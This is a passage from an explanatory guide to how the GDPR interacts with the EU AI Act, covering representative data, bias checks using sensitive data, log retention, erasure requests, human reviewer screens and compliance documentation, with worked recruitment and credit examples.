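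In the credit example, the bank could measure an error of 12% with 2,500 records, 11% with 10,000 and 10.5% with 40,000. The improvement halves with each fourfold increase in records, so the bank can predict a gain of about a quarter of a percentage point from the next 120,000 and decide whether that gain justifies collecting them. The prediction depends on the new borrowers resembling the earlier ones. If the bank starts lending to students, or a recession changes who defaults, it will have to measure the errors again.

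## Representative data, bias checks and sensitive personal data

The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits how much personal data a developer may use. Article 10 of the AI Act sets data quality requirements, including a check for bias, which may need information on people's ethnic origin, health or religion. The GDPR generally prohibits processing such special-category data. Both GDPR rules apply now, while Article 10 will apply to Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

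### What Articles 10 and 26(4) require

Article 10(3) covers the data that developers use to train a model, adjust it during development (validation) and test it. These data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. If the developer does not train a model, the requirements apply only to the testing data.

For the retail chain's tool for ranking store manager applicants, CVs of software engineers would be largely irrelevant. CVs from Germany alone would not be representative if the provider also sells the tool in Spain, because Article 10(4) requires the provider to take into account the place and setting in which the tool is used. Recording withdrawn applicants as rejected would be an error. Completeness requires only the information needed for the ranking, not each applicant's full life history.

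Under Article 10(2)(f) and (g), the provider must also examine its datasets for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

The chain has a smaller duty under Article 26(4), which requires a deployer to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them. A single CV cannot be representative, so the duty makes most sense for applications as a whole. If the provider designed the tool for people with retail experience and most of the chain's applicants are changing careers, the rankings may be unreliable. The chain can identify this mismatch from the applicants' work history without asking about their ethnic origin.

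### Whether representative data conflict with minimisation

Article 10 of the AI Act sets no minimum amount of data. A dataset can be too large and unrepresentative at the same time, and fixing one problem may help with the other.

Suppose the provider has 200,000 past applications, but only 1,000 come from people over 55, who make up 10% of the people the tool will rank. The provider could remove 154,000 applications from younger people and add 4,000 from older ones. People over 55 would then make up 10% of the dataset, which would be a quarter of its original size. Article 10(3) also allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirements, so the provider can add a small, targeted dataset instead of expanding the whole collection.

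In such cases, Article 10 helps to define which data are "adequate" under the GDPR. Recital 67 of the AI Act supports this reading, since it states that the requirements on errors and completeness should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques. A provider still cannot cite Article 10 to justify processing data it does not need for its purpose.

The two laws are harder to reconcile when the provider needs data on a sensitive trait only to check the tool. The tool can rank store managers without knowing their ethnic origin, but the provider may need that information to find out whether the ranking is fair.

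### Why a bias check needs data on protected traits

A model can still treat people differently because of a trait that has been removed from the data. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, gives a fictional example based on a real audit in the Netherlands. A government body looks for students who falsely claim to live away from their parents, which gets them a larger grant. Its system uses the type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. None of these reveals a student's ethnic origin, but any of them, alone or in combination, may be closely associated with it.

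To find out, the government body has to compare the three factors with the students' actual ethnic origin. If the factors accurately predict ethnic origin, they act as a proxy for it. Public statistics by postcode would probably not be enough, since they describe the general population rather than students who receive a grant. In the real audit, the auditors had no sensitive data and tested for bias against broader groups that the law does not specifically protect. Such a test can give a first impression, but it cannot show how the system affects a particular ethnic group.

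EU equality directives protect six characteristics. Four of them are also special-category data under the GDPR: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The other two, age and gender, are not, so the chain can check for bias on either without an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR. It still needs a legal basis and must collect no more data than necessary.

A bias check can show where to look more closely, but even with the right data, a statistical difference does not settle whether discrimination is unlawful. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, note that EU law has no fixed threshold like the "80% rule" in the United States, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. A court looks at the circumstances, including whether the employer can justify the practice.

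### How many people a bias check needs

Suppose the provider wants to know how often its tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants from an ethnic minority. For a random sample, a standard formula gives the number of people it needs:

*n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²*

Here *p* is the expected rate of wrong rejections, *d* is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a rate of 20% and a margin of 3 percentage points:

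*n = 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.03² ≈ 683*

All 683 people must belong to the group and be qualified for the job. If the group makes up 5% of applicants and a tenth of them are qualified, only one application in 200 is useful, so the provider needs about 136,600 applications. For a group that makes up 95% of applicants, about 7,200 would be enough.

If the provider accepts a margin of error of 6 points, it needs only 171 people and about 34,200 applications, but a measured rate of 20% would then be compatible with a true rate from 14% to 26%. The provider also needs a comparison group. If both samples contain 683 people and both rates are near 20%, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.2 points, so a measured gap of 3 points could be due to chance.

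Targeted sampling can greatly reduce the amount of data. The table leaves out the comparison group and assumes that everyone answers.

| How the provider finds 683 people | Applications to process | People to ask about ethnic origin |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every applicant | 136,600 | 136,600 |
| Identify qualified applicants first and ask only them | 136,600 | 13,660 |
| Invite members of the group through a community organisation | 6,830 | 6,830 |
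| Invite only qualified members, such as working store managers | 683 | 683 |

Asking only qualified applicants removes nine tenths of the sensitive questions without making the sample less representative. Inviting volunteers instead removes more, but they may differ from real applicants. Volunteers who already work as store managers, for example, may write better CVs, and the check would then underestimate how often the tool rejects qualified applicants.

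Someone must also decide who is qualified, without relying on the tool under test. If the provider counts applicants as qualified only when its tool ranks them highly, the rate of wrong rejections will be zero by definition. He and colleagues, who worked with staff of the job site InfoJobs, consider it unfeasible to assess applicants manually across large numbers of vacancies. They suggest combining human and automated assessment, because another algorithm's matching score may have its own bias.

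Their test covered 1,778,532 applications for 8,429 vacancies, or about 211 per vacancy. With the proportions in the example above, each vacancy would attract about one qualified member of the minority group, far too few to check each vacancy separately. Combining vacancies provides enough data but can hide local differences, since one large department with fair results may outweigh several small ones with unfair results. He and colleagues therefore recommend publishing two averages, one weighted by size and one that gives each unit equal weight.

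### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data for bias checks. The AI omnibus replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which covers more organisations.

| | Article 4a(1) | Article 4a(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers of high-risk systems; providers and deployers of other AI systems and models |
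| Permitted purpose | Detecting and correcting bias in accordance with Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | Detecting and correcting biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination |
| Duty to check for bias | Yes, under Article 10 once it applies | None under Article 4a |

Organisations can already use Article 4a because the omnibus did not postpone the part of the AI Act that contains it. Recital 9 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 explains that providers should be able to prepare for Article 10 before they have to comply with it.

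Processing must be "strictly necessary" under both paragraphs. A provider cannot show this by citing a general wish to be fair, which is too vague. It should identify the trait and the kind of error it wants to examine, then work out how many people it needs data from. If asking 13,660 qualified applicants about their ethnic origin is enough, asking all 136,600 applicants is not strictly necessary. Asking about religion would require a separate reason.

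Article 4a also sets six conditions, all of which apply to everyone who relies on it:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
- The sensitive data are subject to technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation. The provider could store ethnic origin under a code, in a separate database that its product team cannot open.
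- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, under strict controls, and the organisation documents that access.
- Other parties do not receive or otherwise access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its GDPR records of processing explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

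The limit on reuse still applies after a successful bias check. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a company that collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and then uses the data for other purposes, which breaches both the AI Act and the GDPR.

The condition on other parties causes practical difficulties. The provider knows how the model works and must check it, but the retail chain has the applications, and Article 4a does not let the chain send applicants' ethnic origin to the provider. The extension to deployers lets the chain run the check itself and give the provider only group totals, provided these are large enough not to identify anyone.

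It is unclear whether "other parties" includes a cloud company that stores the data on the provider's instructions. The GDPR does not count such a processor as a "third party", but Article 4a uses a different term. Punzi and colleagues advise providers to check that cloud storage and testing environments do not allow external access. Encrypting the data with keys that the cloud company does not hold would be a sensible precaution.

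If a bias check finds nothing to correct, the provider must delete the sensitive data when the retention period ends. It may have to collect new data if it later updates the model. It should therefore plan to keep the method and the group results as evidence after deleting the individual answers.

### The authorities' objections to the Commission's draft

The EDPB and the EDPS supported the extension in principle in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January. They accepted that undetected bias could harm more people than checking for it, and that no list of high-risk systems can include every dangerous one. They objected to the draft's loose wording, and the legislator accepted most of their objections.

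| Recommendation | Final text |
|---|---|
| Restore "strictly necessary", which the draft had replaced with "necessary" or "necessary and proportionate" | Accepted in both paragraphs |
| Limit the wider permission to the types of bias mentioned in Article 10(2) | Accepted in Article 4a(2) |
| Outside high-risk systems, require a sufficiently serious risk of adverse effects | Not adopted in those words |
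| Give examples of systems outside the high-risk list that justify such checks | Recital 9 mentions tools that assess applications for public permits or licences |
| Clarify whether the new paragraph creates a duty to check for bias | It expressly creates none |

The lack of a seriousness test makes little difference in most cases, because Article 4a(2) covers only biases likely to have the listed effects, and a minor effect would rarely make the use of health or ethnic data strictly necessary. A separate test would still have helped in borderline cases, such as a shop that wants to know whether its film recommendations suit people of different religions equally well. Under the final text, the shop has to argue about fundamental rights and necessity, whereas the authorities' test would have directly addressed whether the harm was serious enough.

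The authorities also stressed that data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of this processing. Article 4a does not mention supervision, but the GDPR already gives them the power to supervise it.

### Whether the permission is still too narrow

Before the text was final, He and colleagues argued that both Article 10(5) and the Commission's proposal covered only training, validation and testing datasets. On this reading, a provider would have no permission to use sensitive data to monitor results after launch, even though Article 72 requires it to monitor compliance throughout the system's lifetime. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025) supports this narrow reading, since it interprets the bias rule in Article 10(2)(g) as concerning the input to algorithms.

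The final text partly solves this problem. Article 4a(2) does not mention datasets, and recital 9 refers to biases that result from deployers' actions, so the chain can probably use sensitive data to check its real rankings. Article 4a(1) still ties the provider to Article 10(2), so the provider has a narrower permission than the chain. This is odd, because the provider has a duty to monitor the system, while Article 4a does not oblige the chain to check anything.

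The provider could argue that recent applications are testing data for the next version of its tool. This is convincing if it does use them this way, but less so if it has no update planned. Letting deployers check is safer, although a small employer may have neither the expertise nor enough applicants.

Another gap concerns outside experts. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that the first draft gave data brokers no route to collect sensitive data for providers. The final text also provides none, and its ban on access by other parties may exclude independent auditors too. Keeping brokers out is reasonable, since they might accumulate large amounts of sensitive data. The case for excluding auditors is weaker, because they could work under the same access and confidentiality rules as the provider's staff.

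There are good reasons to be cautious about a broader permission. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* points out that storing sensitive data is risky, that organisations could abuse an exception, and that having the data does not guarantee that developers can remove the bias. These arguments weigh against allowing more parties to hold the data for longer, but they are less persuasive against monitoring after launch, because a tool can pass its tests and still treat a new group of applicants unfairly.

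### Article 9 of the GDPR and the proposed new exception

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing special-category data unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but job applicants may feel unable to refuse an employer. Article 9(2)(g) also allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest under EU or national law. That law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain suitable, specific safeguards.

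Article 4a is meant to be such a law, which explains its long list of conditions. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that had created an exception for bias checks.

An organisation that relies on Article 4a must still comply with the rest of the GDPR, including Article 6, which requires a legal basis for processing any personal data. Recital 9 of the AI omnibus calls Article 4a a "legal basis", but a careful provider will record an Article 6 basis as well. Once Article 10 of the AI Act applies, the provider can rely on its legal obligation to check for bias. Until then, a private company will probably have to rely on its legitimate interests and show that they outweigh the effect on applicants.

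The GDPR omnibus proposal would add a different exception, Article 9(2)(k), for special-category data in the development and operation of AI. The controller would first have to take measures to avoid collecting such data, then remove any it found anyway. If removal took disproportionate effort, the controller would have to keep the data from influencing the system's outputs or reaching others.

This exception is meant for sensitive data that end up in a large dataset by accident, such as a remark about someone's illness in text from a website. It would not help with a bias check, for which the provider collects sensitive data on purpose. The EDPB and the EDPS assessed the GDPR proposal separately in *EDPB-EDPS Joint opinion 2/2026* (11 February 2026). The proposal is not yet law, so nobody can rely on the exception.

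### What the alternatives can and cannot detect

A provider that relies on Article 4a has to show that other data would not be effective, so it needs to know how well the alternatives work. With synthetic data or proxies, it may not have to ask anyone about a sensitive trait. Using trusted third parties or voluntary samples still involves sensitive data, but usually relies on consent instead of Article 4a.

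| Method | Can detect | Cannot reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Whether the tool reacts to a name or another detail in otherwise identical CVs | How often it wrongly rejects real applicants |
| Proxies, such as postcode or surname | Large differences between areas or types of name | The true size of the difference between ethnic groups |
| Trusted third party | Differences between groups, without giving the employer individual answers | Differences affecting people who do not take part |
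| Voluntary sample | Large differences, if willingness to answer is unrelated to the result | The true rate, if rejected applicants answer less often |

VU Amsterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy* describes privacy-preserving methods for bias checks as understudied, so a provider should test its chosen method before relying on it.

**Synthetic data** are a good starting point. The provider can invent 500 CVs, give each one two different names and compare the rankings without processing anyone's personal data. But real applicants from different groups may also differ in their schools, career breaks or choice of words, and the test will miss any bias linked to details the provider did not vary. A computer can generate more realistic CVs from real ones, but in talk slides published by CNIL (2023), van Bekkum warns of a trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

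**Proxies** tend to make differences look smaller. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants from a minority and 20% of the others. The provider guesses ethnic origin from surnames. 60% of the people it assigns to the minority belong to it, as do 2% of those it assigns to the majority. If these mistakes are unrelated to the rankings, the provider will measure rates of 26% and 20.2%, so a gap of 10 points will look like one of less than 6.

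Guessing applicants' ethnic origin also does not avoid Article 9 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice held in 2022 (C-184/20) that Article 9 covers data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait. A list of applicants with their presumed ethnic origin is therefore likely to be special-category data, even if some of the guesses are wrong. Comparing results by postcode, without assigning an ethnic origin to anyone, is less intrusive but even less precise.

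**A trusted third party** can keep individual applicants' answers from the employer. In the system that He and colleagues propose, applicants may state their ethnic origin on a separate website run by an independent body, such as a research centre. The body turns the answer into a number and splits it into two parts, neither of which reveals the answer by itself. For example, it could split the code 3 into 61 and −58, send 61 to the employer, keep −58 and delete the original.

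The employer and the independent body then use multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. They learn the rejection rate for each group but not any applicant's ethnic origin. The system creates a dummy value for each person who does not answer, so the employer cannot tell who took part. The protection depends on the two organisations following the procedure and not combining their parts.

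The trial with InfoJobs data took about 46 minutes, which shows that the calculation is practical on a large scale. However, the company simulated the independent body itself and used only age and gender, which applicants had already provided. The trial therefore did not test whether applicants would trust an outside body with information about their ethnic origin, or how many would answer.

**Voluntary samples** can be biased in a way that more data does not correct. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 200 out of 1,000 qualified applicants from a minority. If 40% of the accepted applicants answer the survey but only 20% of the rejected ones do, the provider receives 320 answers from accepted applicants and 40 from rejected ones. It will calculate a wrongful rejection rate of 11% (40 of 360) instead of 20%. Ten times as many applicants would give the same wrong rate with a smaller margin of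 error, which would make it look more reliable.

He and colleagues propose asking applicants only after they know the result of their application, so that they do not feel pressure to consent. This makes valid consent more likely, but it may also make rejected applicants less willing to answer. The researchers leave open how the result affects participation. They suggest statistical corrections for missing answers, but these depend on assumptions about those who did not respond. An employer could test those assumptions with a short, voluntary follow-up survey of non-respondents, run by the same independent body.

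## Logs and review screens that hold personal data

Human oversight uses personal data in every case that a person reviews, whereas an organisation may check its AI system for bias once or twice a year. A recruiter needs facts about an applicant in order to disagree with the software's ranking. Anyone who later checks the recruiter's work needs a record of what the software proposed and what the recruiter did.

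The GDPR already governs review screens and records. The AI Act's logging duties will apply to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council left the wording of those duties unchanged in the AI omnibus.

### What organisations must log

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system after selling it, and let the deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 lists what an entry must contain only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a recruitment tool has to decide whether to log only an applicant's score or the whole CV.

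The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, supports keeping logs small. It explains that traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An authority or the provider should be able to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Neither check requires an applicant's address or hobbies. For the retail chain's tool, an entry could record that at 10:02 on 8 March 2028, version 4.1 of the model ranked application 7F3 in 212th place out of 300, and that recruiter R2 moved it to the shortlist because the software had misread the CV.

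The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging more, including input and output data, expected outputs and users' changes. Logging complete inputs makes errors easier to reproduce, but for this tool it would create a second archive of CVs.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, to the extent that each controls the logs. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

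If the tool runs on the chain's own servers and the provider cannot reach the logs, only the chain has to keep them. If the provider hosts the tool, it may have to keep logs even after the chain ends the contract. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to delete or return the data at that point unless EU or national law requires storage. The contract should state who keeps which logs, because a second full copy would seldom be necessary.

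A recruiter's separate notes are not automatically generated logs, so the six-month minimum retention period does not cover them. PANELFIT's *Introducing safeguards and minimizing risks*, from an EU-funded research project, tells controllers to record every decision an AI tool makes and to note whether the person affected requested human intervention or contested the decision, and whether the result changed. The GDPR does not explicitly require these records, but a controller without them will struggle to demonstrate that it respected people's rights.

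### Faces and names in biometric logs

For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) sets a minimum list. The system must be able to log:

- when each use started and ended;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result under the two-person rule.

Suppose a football stadium scans 30,000 spectators, the software reports 12 matches, and reviewers reject nine of them. If "match" means the software's result rather than the reviewers' conclusion, the minimum log contains all 12 matched faces, but not those of the other spectators. That is the better reading, because an auditor who saw only confirmed matches could not tell how often the software was wrong. However, it requires the stadium to keep the faces of nine wrongly matched people for at least six months.

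The stadium cannot tell from the log how many banned fans the software missed, because their faces are among the 29,988 that the log does not include. The stadium could measure this by testing the system with volunteers, which would be much less intrusive than storing every face.

Under Article 26(10), if a court refuses to authorise a police search of recorded footage, police must delete the personal data linked to that search, even if six months have not passed.

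### The six-month minimum and storage limitation

Under Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, a controller may keep data that identifies people for only as long as its purposes require. It may keep the data longer for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, with safeguards. The article sets no fixed period, so the controller has to choose one and be able to justify it.

Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law, in particular data protection law. The GDPR allows storage that a legal obligation requires, so each law defers to the other. If the retail chain has no practical use for its log entries after three months, it could argue that storage limitation requires it to delete them. Its best support is Article 2(7) of the AI Act, under which the Act does not affect the GDPR.

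The better reading is that the six-month minimum applies unless a more specific rule sets another period, as Article 26(10) does. The GDPR contains no general period that could "provide otherwise", and letting each deployer shorten the period after its own assessment would defeat the purpose of a minimum. Data minimisation still limits what the entries contain during the six months, and storage limitation governs how long they may be kept afterwards. The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact, which could confirm or reject this reading. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in June 2026 that the final version could follow by the end of the year.

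datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That is accurate for logs, but an employer should not extend it to the whole applicant file, which Article 26(6) does not cover.

prEN 18229-1 could lead to much longer storage. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires providers to set log retention so that it lasts until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A pattern of rejecting qualified women might take years to emerge, and some harm never comes to light, so this rule has no natural end date. A standard cannot set aside the GDPR. A provider that follows the draft should therefore estimate how long such harm normally takes to appear and set a date on that basis.

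### A rejected applicant who asks for erasure

Suppose the chain's tool ranks an application for a job in Germany on 8 March 2028, and the applicant receives a rejection on 22 March. On 10 April the applicant asks the chain to erase everything. Article 17 of the GDPR generally requires erasure once the chain no longer needs the data. It makes exceptions for data needed to comply with a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

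Under German equality law, a rejected applicant normally has two months from receiving the rejection to demand compensation in writing, and three months from that demand to sue. In this case the demand must arrive by 22 May, and the last possible day to sue is 22 August.

| Data | What the chain may do | Ground | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV, interview notes, score and reasons for the rejection | Keep them, with restricted access | Defence against legal claims, Article 17(3)(e) GDPR | About the end of June if no claim arrives; otherwise the end of the dispute |
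| Automatic log entry | Keep it under a code | Legal obligation, Article 17(3)(b) GDPR with Article 26(6) AI Act | 8 September 2028 |
| Copies in the talent pool, recruiters' inboxes and training data | Delete them now | None | – |
| Group totals that identify nobody | Keep them | The GDPR does not cover anonymous data | No limit |

The end of June leaves a few weeks for late post or for a claim that the applicant files directly with a court. If the same events had happened in 2026, the chain would have had no duty under Article 26(6), so it would have needed another reason to keep the log entry into July.

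The EDPB's 2018 guidelines on sending data outside the EU say that the mere possibility of future proceedings does not justify a transfer under an exception worded similarly to the one for erasure. One could argue from this that a claim nobody has made is also too speculative to justify refusing erasure. But a company can postpone a transfer until someone sues, whereas it cannot restore a CV it has erased. A short legal deadline also gives the chain a definite date for deletion.

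The objection is stronger where the deadline is long. In France, an employee or applicant has five years from discovering discrimination to bring a civil claim. After the first few months, a French employer should at least reduce the file to what a court would need, such as the qualifications, the score and the reasons for the rejection. In Germany, the two months can start later if the applicant does not learn of the discrimination right away. The chain should extend storage only when it has a concrete reason, such as a bias check with worrying results, because the mere possibility of late discovery would otherwise let it keep every CV indefinitely.

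Other applicants for the same job may also sue, and the chain would then have to compare their CVs with this one. Article 17(3)(e) is not limited to claims by the person who asks for erasure. But the chain will usually need only the applicant's experience, qualifications and score for that comparison, stored under a code without a name or telephone number.

Erasure can also harm the applicant's case. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, and those facts may be in the chain's records. An applicant who has not decided whether to sue should request a copy of the data under Article 15 of the GDPR before asking for erasure, or ask the chain under Article 18 to restrict the use of the data instead.

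### How much a reviewer should see

Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025) summarises the EDPS's view that operators need all the information necessary to understand and evaluate a decision. The word "necessary" leaves open whether operators need more than the data the model used.

| What the screen shows | Mistakes a recruiter can find | Mistakes that remain hidden |
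|---|---|---|
| The score and the data the model used | A low score despite ten years of relevant experience | Experience that the software failed to extract from the CV |
| The original CV as well | The extraction error | Relevant facts that the CV omits |
| The applicant's own explanation as well | A career break that the tool treated as unemployment | Facts that nobody has provided |

A recruiter who sees only the model's data can question how the model weighed the facts but not whether the facts were right or complete. The recruiter should therefore see the source document and be able to add information from the applicant, as the child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania could use facts that the algorithm lacked. An employer that shows recruiters only a score in the name of data minimisation misapplies the principle, which also requires data to be *adequate*.

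Showing the recruiter everything the organisation holds would go too far. WP251, the authorities' guidance on automated decisions, refers to all the *relevant* data, and an applicant's old customer complaint to the chain is not relevant to a job. A sensible screen would show the model's data next to the CV and let the recruiter open further documents when a question arises. A busy recruiter may not open documents that require another click, so those that often change the result should be visible from the start.

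Staff need to open fewer files when a decision is solely automated. The United Kingdom's data protection authority, the ICO, notes that people need to intervene in such a system only in individual cases, to safeguard someone's rights. If the chain lawfully automates a decision, its staff can leave an applicant's file closed until the applicant asks for a review. A recruiter has to open every file if the chain relies on human involvement to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives applicants more human attention but also exposes their data to more people.

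### Whether to hide protected traits

A recruiter who cannot see an applicant's name, photograph or age has less opportunity to discriminate. Experiments with anonymous job applications, which did not involve AI, had mixed results. Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans (2012) found that in Gothenburg, anonymous applications gave women and people of non-Western origin a better chance of an interview, but only the women received more job offers. In France, Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon (2015) found that companies using anonymous CVs became less likely to interview and hire candidates from minorities.

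One explanation for the French result is that the companies had volunteered, and many may already have been treating minority candidates favourably. Another is that anonymity hid context that would have led recruiters to excuse a weakness, such as a period of unemployment. The second explanation matters for oversight. If a tool gives an applicant a low score because of a two-year gap in employment, a recruiter who cannot see that the applicant was on parental leave or had cancer has no reason to disagree.

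The chain can often show the relevant fact without revealing the trait behind it. A note that reads "two years of approved leave, do not count as unemployment" explains an employment gap without disclosing a diagnosis. Someone outside the hiring team has to write the note, and the recruiter has to trust it. This method does not work if the decision depends on the trait itself, for example when a disabled applicant requests an adapted interview.

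The chain can still detect bias if it hides traits from recruiters, because bias appears in group results rather than in single files. It can give group totals to the person who monitors the tool as a whole, and keep each trait off the recruiters' screens unless that trait explains something in the case.

### Logs as a way of monitoring staff

Logs also contain personal data about reviewers. If an entry shows that recruiter R2 opened an application at 10:02:10 and accepted the ranking at 10:02:48, the chain knows that the review took 38 seconds. A month of entries shows how fast each recruiter works, when they take breaks and how often they disagree with the software.

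prEN 18229-1 defines an "event" broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur, so a provider could log an alert to which the recruiter did not respond. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft international logging standard 24970, gives a user's override as an example of a logged event and allows an entry to identify the user. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the same draft calls for user IDs "where privacy permits".

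Only the rule on remote biometric identification expressly requires a log to identify reviewers. For other systems, IAPP lists the reviewer's name among the evidence a deployer should have. The chain can meet both concerns by naming its overseers in a separate staffing record and using codes for them in the log.

The GDPR requires the chain to tell recruiters about this data collection, have a legal basis for it and respect purpose limitation. As with job applicants, consent is rarely a suitable basis. Many countries have additional rules. In Germany, for example, the works council has a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. From December 2027, Article 26(7) of the AI Act will also require employers to inform workers who will be "subject to" a high-risk system. It is unclear whether this includes recruiters who only oversee the tool, but the GDPR already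 gives them a right to much of the same information.

If the chain uses AI to evaluate recruiters from their logs, that AI may also be high-risk and need human oversight of its own, because Annex III lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

Monitoring can also weaken the oversight it is supposed to prove. The EDPS wants operators to be able to act independently without fear of repercussions. Recruiters who expect a reprimand for spending ten minutes on a difficult CV may rush it. Time on screen is also a poor measure of care, since a recruiter may read a printed CV or leave a file open during lunch. Organisations can use logs to measure reviewers' accuracy, but should keep this separate from pay and discipline unless there are signs of serious misconduct.

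Applicants may want to know who reviewed their case. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), a bank customer who had also worked for the bank asked which employees had consulted his data. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that people can find out when and why an organisation consulted their data. They are not entitled to the names of employees who acted on the organisation's instructions, unless they need the names to exercise their rights effectively and the employees' own rights are taken into account. A rejected applicant can therefore normally learn that a recruiter opened the file on 8 March, but not the recruiter's name.

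### What privacy measures cost an auditor

The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to protect logged information in a way that reflects the different purposes of the people who use it. The technical documentation must justify the criteria for logging events and any privacy-related constraints. Justifying the constraints helps an auditor understand why a field is missing, but readers could infer from this requirement that leaving out personal data is the exception. Under the GDPR, the controller must justify including personal data.

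Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical basis and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. Neither was final in June 2026, and prEN 18229-1 is due for publication on 30 May 2027, six months before the duties start for Annex III systems. Its clause 5.4.3 is headed "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy", but the text of the clause is not public. Until the full text is final, providers can choose among established measures, but each makes an auditor's work harder in some way.

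| Measure | Benefit | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Codes instead of names | People who read the log do not see whom it concerns | Cannot ask the applicant or recruiter what happened |
| Separate storage of the key to the codes | One employee cannot identify people alone | Has to wait for a second person, and loses the link if the key is lost |
| Tiered access | Technicians see error codes, while legal staff can see the case | May miss a cause that is visible only at a higher level |
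| References instead of copies | The log does not become a second archive of CVs | Cannot reconstruct the case after someone changes or deletes the original |
| Fixed deletion dates | Nobody keeps data out of habit | Loses evidence of rare or slow problems |

Using codes instead of names does little to hide recruiters' identities in a small office. If three people review applications and only one works on Saturdays, a manager can identify that person from the timestamps. The chain could round the times in the copy it gives to managers and keep the exact times for investigations.

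**Separate keys** also help to reconcile deletion with reliable logs. An auditor wants a log that nobody can alter, but it is hard to erase data from such a log. The chain could encrypt each applicant's details with a separate key and destroy that key on the deletion date. The entry would still show that an event took place, but the applicant's details would be unreadable. The chain must also destroy any backup of the key, and if it destroys the wrong key, it loses the evidence encrypted with it.

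With **references**, the log records the CV's file number and a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the applicant later produces the CV in court, an auditor can check whether it is the file the tool ranked, even though the chain has deleted its copy. If neither side has the file, nobody can recover its contents from the fingerprint. A screenshot of the review screen, which the ISO/IEC draft mentions as a possible log entry, preserves exactly what the recruiter saw, but it also copies everything else on the screen.

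**Fixed deletion dates** hinder the search for rare faults most. Suppose the chain receives 300 applications a month and the software misreads one CV in 500. Six months of logs would cover 1,800 applications and contain only three or four such errors, which would look like isolated mistakes. Two years of logs would contain about 14. The chain can delete individual entries on time and keep monthly totals for each type of error, provided the totals are large enough not to identify anyone. An auditor can then track known types of error for years but can't search the deleted entries for a type that nobody counted.

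## Documents and tests that show compliance

An authority inspecting a bank's credit-scoring tool will need more than the tool's logs. It may want to know why the bank collects each piece of data, who oversees the tool and whether those people notice its mistakes. The GDPR already requires the bank to be able to explain why it collects the data. The AI Act's documentation duties will apply to Annex III systems, such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

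### Who has to prove compliance

Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the controller is responsible for following the data protection principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. If a customer complains that a bank collects too much data, the bank has to show why it needs the data. If it cannot, it breaches Article 5(2), even if a good reason exists. The bank may write its explanation after the complaint, but a dated document from the planning stage is better evidence, because Article 25 requires controllers to consider the principles at that stage.

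The AI Act has a similar rule for providers. Under Article 16, if a national authority makes a reasoned request, a provider must demonstrate that its high-risk system meets the requirements. Deployers must cooperate with the authorities, and they need evidence that they have met their own duties.

| Duty | Main record | Who holds it | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only necessary data (Article 5 GDPR) | Reasons for each type of data, test results, deletion records | Controller | Now |
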